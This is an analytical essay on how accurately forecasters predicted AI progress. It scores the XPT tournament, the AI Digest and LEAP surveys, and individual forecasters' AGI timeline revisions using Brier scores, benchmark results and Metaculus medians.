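AI won Olympiad gold, so the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.835, where lower is better. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If AI had not won gold by the deadline, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.0074. The experts' higher probability therefore improved their score by 0.12 relative to the superforecasters', and would have worsened it by 0.007 if AI had not won. Of the two forecasts, the experts' had the better expected score if the true chance was above about 5.5%, the midpoint between them.

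The groups differ more on the logarithmic score, which is 3.77 for the superforecasters and 2.45 for the experts. The experts' score is lower, and therefore better, because they thought the event 3.7 times as likely, whereas on the Brier score both forecasts are close to the worst possible.

### Accuracy on all 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On those 38, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

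The experts' advantage on AI disappeared partly because of questions on which expecting fast progress was a mistake. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did on all these technologies, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. AI results alone therefore can't show whether forecasters understood language models or were hopeful about technology in general.

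Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules are hard to beat on unlikely events that do not happen and quantities that move slowly, which many of the questions concerned. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

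### Four misses or one surprise

The Olympiad result proves little by itself, because someone who makes 38 independent, perfectly calibrated forecasts of 2.3% has a 59% chance of seeing at least one of the events happen. The question would also have remained open if AI had still been failing in 2025, so it has an answer only because AI won gold early.

The percentages for the three test scores are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, since the chance of any exact score would be close to zero. A calibrated forecaster's percentage is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so it averages 50%. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is close to that average, which puts the result near the middle of their range. The superforecasters' 7.2% on MMLU means the result was high in their range but still below their 95th percentile. In August 2023, Metaculus users gave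 even odds that the MMLU score would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so they expected a somewhat higher score than the actual one.

The strength of the four results as evidence depends on how independent they were. If they were independent, the chance that a calibrated forecaster would do this badly is about 0.8% for the superforecasters and 13% for the experts, using Fisher's method, a standard way to combine such percentages. If a single surprise moved all four, they count as one result, and the chance is somewhere near the averages in the table, roughly one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts.

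The results are probably much closer to a single surprise, because the same language models read passages, answer exam questions and solve mathematics problems. For example, GPT-4 set the MMLU record in 2023, and a version of it with further training set the MATH record of the same period. These four questions therefore give some evidence that the superforecasters underestimated language models, but hardly any that the experts were badly calibrated.

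The Hypermind results strengthen the case, but less than their number suggests, because they came from the same line of progress. The strongest evidence against the forecasters who missed is that some of them missed again after a warning. Hypermind's crowd underestimated MMLU two years in a row, and the superforecasters' October forecasts were too low even though they had seen Minerva. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made better forecasts with the same public information, which shows that the others could have made better use of it.

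The direction of the error was less consistent on other AI questions. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled Metaculus questions that found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. On QuALITY, the crowd median for the hard questions in Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (2022) was 80.6, but the result was 69.7, below the crowd's lower quartile. Lifland moved his date for advanced AI earlier after the misses, but a commenter under his *Personal forecasting retrospective* advised against updating too strongly on so few data points. The commenter thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average AI question, but not by enough to outweigh the earlier analysis.

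### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

The tournament's organisers wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is a weak test of whose AI forecasts to trust. The accuracy scores combine AI questions with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, which someone can get right without knowing much about AI. As a group, the experts were more worried about AI in the long run and did better on the four AI questions, but their results on four related questions can't establish that their long-run view deserves more trust.

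*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. These tournaments would supply many more AI outcomes, but it could take years to learn whether forecasters who succeed at such lead times also succeed at longer ones. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

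## Forecasts made between late 2024 and 2026 of near-term progress

Two projects have since collected short-range forecasts from large groups. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, surveyed forecasters at the end of 2024 about where AI would be a year later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the XPT, started a monthly panel in June 2025. Forecasters in both projects often expected slower progress than occurred. The size and sometimes the direction of their errors depended on what the question measured and on the week in which they answered.

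### AI Digest's survey of late 2024

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most respondents came through the site's newsletter and social media. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

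Five questions each covered the best score on a different benchmark by the end of 2025. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. SWE-bench Verified has real software bugs to fix, Cybench has hacking-competition tasks, OSWorld has everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath has very hard math problems with checkable answers. Other questions covered company revenue, public concern, and whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models.

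| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
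| Cybersecurity risk rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Model autonomy risk rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Persuasion risk rises to high | Medium | 40% chance | Void |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The median for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, while those for OSWorld and Cybench were 13 and 20 points too low.

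Some of these errors came from the starting figures. The organisers told respondents that the record on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, and adding that gain to 45% would have halved the error. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from the 72% that OpenAI reported for its o3 model, which was the best of five attempts. The survey's rules allowed only one attempt, which made the record that December 62%. The OSWorld result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's owners changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

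The revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Its starting value used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI later estimated that the three companies' total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from a starting value of $6.4 billion, so the old starting value accounts for roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8-fold, which few people had foreseen. The same respondents expected public concern to more than quadruple, but it rose by about half.

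The median forecasts for the three resolved risk ratings have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% every time. The 0.49 is for the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and without it the average is 0.14. In May 2025 AI Digest (2025) expected to void that question because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes.

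On each question, more than a third of respondents also gave an 80% interval. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, compared with 58% for revenue. All the intervals for a question are checked against the same outcome, so good coverage on five related benchmarks is modest evidence of calibration.

### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks into the survey and reported a FrontierMath score of 24%, up from a previous record of 2%. People who had already answered gave a median year-end forecast of roughly 11%, which o3 had passed before the year began and which was about 30 points below the eventual result. Later respondents gave a median of roughly 51%, about 10 points too high.

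The overall median of 40% was therefore accurate only because it combined early answers that were far too low with a larger number of later answers that were somewhat too high. If the survey had closed before the announcement, it would have looked like another large underestimate of progress in mathematics. The two groups were different people, so the gap between them doesn't strictly show anyone revising a forecast, but the announcement is the only event in those weeks likely to explain it.

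Part of the later overshoot may come from a change of measure. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, but the final result used Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

The o3 announcement also affects comparisons between forecasters, because ranking everyone together favors those who answered after it. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 on the leaderboard, but eighth among the 138 who answered before it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

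Respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median for HLMI was 2030, but this gives little support for thinking that AI is on track for 2030. The AI Futures Project also remarks that this conclusion would be naive. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected it sooner, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The two groups could agree about benchmark scores in the next year and still disagree about how much those scores matter.

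### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute sends five or six questions to the same people about once a month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to continue for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take part. Participants give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for many questions, and the institute pays them for each survey and gives prizes for accuracy.

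Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, were over-represented. Reweighting the answers to correct for both did not meaningfully change the results.

When the institute launched the panel, it promised in *Introducing LEAP* to assess the panel's accuracy once the questions about 2025 had answers. No such assessment seems to have appeared, so for now the evidence comes from individual questions.

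The clearest miss was in the forecasts for FrontierMath. In the summer of 2025, when the record was 19%, the median expert forecast a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The experts' lead-time ratio for reaching 75% is therefore more than 4. AI Digest's respondents, who answered at least five months earlier, were almost exactly right about the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, so a later forecast origin did not guarantee a better estimate of the pace of progress.

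Another result is ambiguous because the panel worked from an outdated baseline. Most panelists expected generative AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They had seen a baseline of 2% for late 2024, so they expected use to double. The economists behind that baseline later revised their estimate to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the panel had seen 4.1% and again expected a doubling, it would have forecast about 8%, which would have been too high.

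In the second wave, the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The middle half of experts' forecasts for 2040 ranged from 30% to 81%. Superforecasters also had a median of about 20% for 2030. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that his 2027 forecast is so low because a problem counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute has accepted the solution, after its two-year wait.

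Under that rule, a forecast can score well on the question and still be wrong about what AI can do. The Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI published in September 2026 still needs the institute's acceptance, which could take several years, so the 2027 question will resolve as no unless the institute had a solution from 2025 to consider. Mayland's 2% forecast will then earn an almost perfect Brier score. The institute took seven years to recognize the only earlier solution to a Millennium Prize problem. If it takes that long again, the 2030 question will also resolve as no.

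LEAP asked experts what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. For the "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any software engineer and invents new cancer treatments, the answer was 23%. The institute first reported this widely quoted result as a 23% chance of the scenario happening by 2030. But an expert could expect a scenario to get 23% of the votes and still think it almost certain to lose. The institute changed its wording after readers objected, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the error.

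### LEAP's eighth wave

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at the stricter 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
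| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the wave opened. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the 210 days that Greenblatt gave for the longer record. His 135-day doubling time for 2025 would have given a forecast of about 5.6 hours. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt's rates are for 50% success. Todd's own forecast was 6 hours.

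The panelists' forecasts for reaching 8 hours are hard to reconcile with their forecasts for 2026. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only 1.2 doublings. If that takes until 2030, each doubling lasts at least 2.4 years, about four times as long as the experts' forecast for 2026 implies. The public's answers imply more than seven years per doubling. It seems more likely that many panelists did not check one answer against the other than that they expected progress to slow abruptly after 2026.

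The wave also included a question about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25th percentile of 2039 and a 75th of 2065. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047.

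These dates exclude the 20% chance of no agreement by 2100. For a forecaster with the median expert's answers, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and the overall median date falls in the late 2050s. News reports that quote 2050 beside an unconditional median date make the experts look several years more optimistic than they are.

### The same people nine months later

The eighth wave repeated a question from the first about AI's impact by 2040. The question uses the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (of the century) and agriculture at 9 (of the millennium). The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times are a much larger matched group than the 49 researchers whom Zhang and colleagues recontacted in 2019.

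The experts' mean expected level rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. Overall, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised their answer by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

A coherent forecaster should expect revisions to average zero, but everyone in the group had followed the same nine months of AI news. Their shared rise therefore counts as little more than one observation and does not show that the first forecasts were biased. The 11% who moved sharply down are harder to explain, since one full point on the scale separates credit cards from electricity. Some of them may have forgotten their first answer or read the scale differently the second time. The same noise would have moved other people up by more than a point, so the change due to news is probably much smaller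 than the individual movements.

The superforecasters closed about half the gap between themselves and the experts. If they kept moving towards the experts' previous answers, their revisions would be predictable, which would suggest that they update too slowly on AI news. Two waves are too few to establish this, but the XPT superforecasters' low forecasts of test scores make it worth checking. The answers are full distributions, so the institute could also apply Augenblick and Rabin's test of excess movement.

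### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who joined METR in early 2026, came third in AI Digest's survey. She had overestimated 2025 progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and greatly underestimated revenue. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her forecast above that in case the faster recent pace continued.

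Weeks later, in a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called this forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after the previous record holder. She noted that the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if time horizons could still be measured by then.

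In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That estimate passed Cotra's January median about six weeks before the deadline but was well within her original range. Reaching 100 hours would take almost two more doublings, or nearly seven months at METR's latest estimated pace. So far, Cotra's January forecast has been closer than her later correction.

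The comparison has two weaknesses. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, and the same models might have scored higher on the kind of tasks Cotra had in mind. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that METR measures some models late and others not at all, so the longest reported time horizon may be shorter than the best model's.

Cotra also named ten tasks. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do each of the first five by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. In August she judged AI's progress on the tasks in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and two AI models did much of the checking.

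| Field | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | On track | Make a festival-style film of over ten minutes | Not done |
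| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra's probabilities implied that about four of the first five milestones and one of the second five would be reached by 31 December. In August, roughly three of the first five and one of the second five had been reached. Cotra felt that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the final counts could still match her forecast almost exactly. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of schedule, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

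### Was nearly everyone too slow?

In October 2026, Todd compared many of these forecasts with events and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. By his account, superforecasters and the public did worst, experts did better, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Besides FrontierMath, he cites LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming. He forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July.

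He gives two reasons for his early errors. First, after progress sped up in 2024, he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a test as continuing the pace of a rise from 2% to 4%. Steady progress at low scores is closer to repeated doubling, so the score would go from 10% to 20%.

The timing of the comparison biases it towards Todd's conclusion. A forecast for December 2026 or 2030 is shown to be too slow as soon as a record score or growing revenue passes it, but a forecast that is too fast can't fail until its date arrives. Todd's own median of $225 billion for 2026 revenue may turn out to be too fast. AI Digest's survey avoids this bias because all its questions closed on the same day, and its medians were too high for SWE-bench Verified and public concern.

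Some individuals also expected faster progress than occurred. In 2025 Greenblatt found the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, including the possibility of 8-hour time horizons by August. When progress proved only somewhat faster than the historical rate, he lowered his probability of AGI before 2029. The *AI 2027* scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, compared with about $65 billion for Anthropic. However, Todd estimates that events overall are moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

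His claim does not extend to the wider economy. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. They deserve only modest credit for this, because assuming no change would have been just as accurate. LEAP's median expert expects white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. It is too early to score that forecast.

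Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. A forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind fits this pattern well. In early 2025 he said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem, and OpenAI's solution came about 20 months later. But AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records three clear misses by other leaders. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site selects the loudest forecasts and had settled only five by September 2026, so its results can't provide a reliable error rate.

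Todd's rule also allows up to three times the stated wait, which would give Musk until the end of 2027. The leaders' boldest forecasts concern jobs, where the rule has the least support. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In August 2025 Musk endorsed a claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. Neither deadline has passed, but large effects on employment had not appeared by October 2026.

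## How the Metaculus crowd and individual forecasters moved their AGI dates

The accuracy of AGI forecasts can't be scored yet, but changes in them can be tracked. Metaculus users have answered the same AGI question since 2020, and the AI Futures Project has published the past medians of two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. These individual records are useful because a crowd's date can move when different people are answering.

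### The Metaculus question

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users for the date on which someone would publicly announce a single AI system able to do four things:

1. Pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it, using text, images and audio.
2. Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, when given suitable robotic hardware.
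3. Score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU, and 90% on average.
4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.

| Origin | Median date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2032 | 12 years |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 years |
| October 2022 | 2040 | 18 years |
| 2023 | 2031 | About 8 years |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
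| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| February 2026 | 2033 | About 7 years |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 years |

The last figure comes from a copy of the question that Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March 2026. The median was only a year or two later on that date than in 2023, although it swung by more than three years in between.

Accounts of the early years conflict. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers charity's review of expert forecasts, puts the median 50 years away in 2020, or about 2070 instead of 2032. Its chart caption calls the same 50 years a mean, which could be decades later than the median, so both dates may be right. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small prediction market that copies the Metaculus rules, also displays an expected year, 2036, which is not comparable with a median either.

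The fall in 2022 and 2023 was large, but probably smaller than news reports suggested. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* put it at about 25 years in a single year, which the table does not support. The Decoder gave the same figure for an easier Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which requires no robotics. But it also reported that this question's median had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in a year, a fall of about 17 years. The median had taken three years to fall 25 years, from 2050 in early 2020.

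Confusing the two questions produces a bigger error. In October 2025 the median for the easier question was August 2027, about six years before the median for the main question.

### What moves a crowd besides evidence

Between February and October 2025, Metaculus's main median date for AGI moved three and a half years later. Some of that delay would have occurred without any bad news about AI. In February, the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. If the first 25 percentage points were spread evenly over the twenty months to October 2026, the eight months that passed without AGI eliminated 10 of them. Rescaling the remaining 90 points to 100% moves the median to the date at which the old curve reached 55%, in late 2031. On that assumption, the passage of time explains about a year and a half of the delay.

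New participants may explain some of the rest. The number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to about 1,800 over the same months. In February the crowd had given AGI roughly a 61% chance by October 2033. If the 300 newcomers had all given it no chance by that date, and everyone counted equally, the combined probability would have been 51%. Newcomers alone could therefore have moved the median to October 2033 only if they were almost certain that AGI would take longer. They could have moved the median far more in the early years, when there were fewer forecasters. The easier question had about 20 at first and 747 by 2023.

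Old forecasts have the opposite effect. A forecast made in 2022 and never updated still counts towards the aggregate, and may put probability on dates that have since passed. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which reduces this effect but makes the median more sensitive to whoever answered last.

Users can also change their forecasts because they reinterpret the rules. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because it includes robotics, and too loose because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A user who decides that assembling the model car will be the last requirement met should give a later date, even in a year when language models improve faster than expected. The question also requires someone to run the tests and announce the results, which could delay resolution after a capable system exists.

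Two other groups gave dates a decade or more later than the Metaculus crowd did in 2023. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters in the 2022 XPT gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under the Metaculus definition. The other group was Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group with Lifland among its leaders. In January 2023 its members' medians averaged 2041, with a standard deviation of nine years.

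### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

The AI Futures Project compiled its two members' forecast dates from old posts, interviews and survey answers. When a source named only a year, the project assumed the middle of that year, and the lead times below use the same assumption. A negative revision means the forecast moved to an earlier date.

| Kokotajlo's origin | Median | Revision (years) | Lead time (years) | Basis or reason |
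|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – | 52 | Reconstructed from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | −20 | 30 | Reconstructed from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | −20 | 9.6 | A 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | −1 | 7.9 | None recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | −2 | 4.5 | Working at OpenAI by then |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 0 | 2.5 | – |
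| February 2025 | 2028 | +1 | 3.4 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic; slower gains from pretraining |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | +1.5 | 4.4 | A conversation with Greenblatt |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | +1 | 4.9 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | −1.5 | 3.2 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |

| Lifland's origin | Median | Revision (years) | Lead time (years) | Basis or reason |
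|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2060 | – | 39 | Recalled later as similar to another forecaster's dates |
| July 2022 | About 2050 | −10 | 28 | Underestimated MATH and MMLU scores |
| January 2024 | 2038 | −12 | 14.5 | Probably GPT-4 and Ajeya Cotra's revised forecast |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | −3 | 11 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | −3 | 7.5 | An early timelines model; high RE-Bench scores |
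| April 2025 | 2031 | −1 | 6.2 | The models published with *AI 2027* |
| July 2025 | 2033 | +2 | 8.0 | Corrections to the model; signs that AI tools slowed programmers |
| November 2025 | 2035 | +2 | 9.6 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | −0.5 | 9.0 | Rounding of the November date |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | −1.5 | 7.2 | Faster growth in time horizons |

Kokotajlo's first two entries are rough. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, his 2018 estimate of 30% by 2040 implies a median of about 2060, and his early 2020 estimate of 40% by 2040 implies about 2047. The first revision would then be 13 years instead of 20. Either way, his probability for 2040 rose by only ten percentage points. The third entry is for a different event, the point after which people can no longer change the outcome, which could come before or after AGI. The apparent fall from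 2070 to 2030 is therefore much less certain than his later revisions.

Even the later dates are given only to the year, so a median that moves from "2027" to "2028" may have changed by a few weeks or by almost two years.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved both medians because its members now thought the time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, down from five and a half. They also gave some weight to the growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after release. In August Lifland and colleagues reported slightly earlier dates again, perhaps partly because they now assumed that nobody would slow AI development. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, six members gave probabilities of 35–65% for AGI before 2028, which implies medians on either side of the start of that year. This is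 probably Lifland's largest revision since early 2024.

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart in April 2025, almost entirely because Lifland changed his. In 2021 he had discounted early dates because he thought people who believed in them were more likely to work on AI safety. Neither man will know how accurate he was until AGI arrives, so Lifland's agreement makes Kokotajlo look prescient but does not show that he was right.

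### An old mode and a new median

In early 2026, some newspapers overstated how far Kokotajlo had pushed back his AGI forecast. They compared his new median, December 2030, with 2027, which was his most likely year (his mode) when the *AI 2027* scenario came out in April 2025. That comparison gives a delay of about three and a half years, but his median had moved by two and a half years.

*The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* also presented Lifland's forecast as Kokotajlo's, although Lifland expected AGI several years later. The AI Futures Project had published a new model, and the model's website initially displayed results based on Lifland's assumptions. A reader who compared the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's median of January 2035 would see a delay of seven and a half years, although neither man had moved his median by more than four years since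 the scenario appeared.

The correct figures were public but easy to miss. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post announcing the scenario, gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had no note about the difference until November 2025, seven months after publication. The project accepts that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode prominently.

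### Other forecasters moved together

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the AGI forecasts of Metaculus, FutureSearch itself and thirteen named people who have each published at least two dated forecasts. The thirteen include Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt, Cotra, Todd, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. AGI here means AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

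In 2023 and 2024, most of these forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier, with Tamay Besiroglu as one exception. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd moved their dates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The direction of these moves is more reliable than their size. FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four dates and admits that some people's definitions of AGI fit its own only loosely. People who have changed their minds also have more reason to publish a second forecast, so a chart that requires two forecasts from each person probably leaves out some people whose views changed less.

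Thirteen people moving the same way provide much less evidence than thirteen independent judgments would. They follow the same model releases and METR measurements, and they influence one another. Kokotajlo credited Lifland and Jurkovic for one revision and Greenblatt for another. In August 2026 he was still partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast AI was speeding up programmers. If the revisions of n people have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as informative as that of

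n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With thirteen people and a correlation of 0.7, which is only a guess, the result is 1.4.

The same news can move forecasters in opposite directions. AI progress in 2025 was slower than in *AI 2027* but faster than many other forecasters had expected. That gave Kokotajlo a reason to move to a later date, and gave someone who had expected AGI in 2060 a reason to move to an earlier one. Todd shifted to an earlier AGI date that year but still underestimated progress on at least one test, forecasting in August 2025 a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year before that deadline.

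### Were the revisions predictable?

According to a FutureSearch post, good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, yet the post's author felt able to do so in April 2026 and took this as a reason to revise at once. The long runs of revisions in the same direction look like evidence that revisions are predictable. Counting the November 2026 forecast, Kokotajlo moved earlier four times, later three times and then earlier twice. Lifland moved earlier five times, later twice and then earlier three times.

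Those runs are weaker evidence than they look. If every revision were equally likely to move the date earlier or later, a series as long as Kokotajlo's would change direction at most twice 14% of the time, and one as long as Lifland's 9% of the time. Both forecasters were also responding to much of the same news, so their series can't count as two separate results. A forecaster who changes their mind once but publishes the change in several steps will also produce a run without having updated slowly.

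Part of the later movement also came from time passing without AGI. If Kokotajlo had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, his median would have moved from mid-2027 to mid-2028 during 2025 because AGI did not arrive. He moved it to December 2030, so roughly two and a half years of the change reflected something he had learned or reconsidered.

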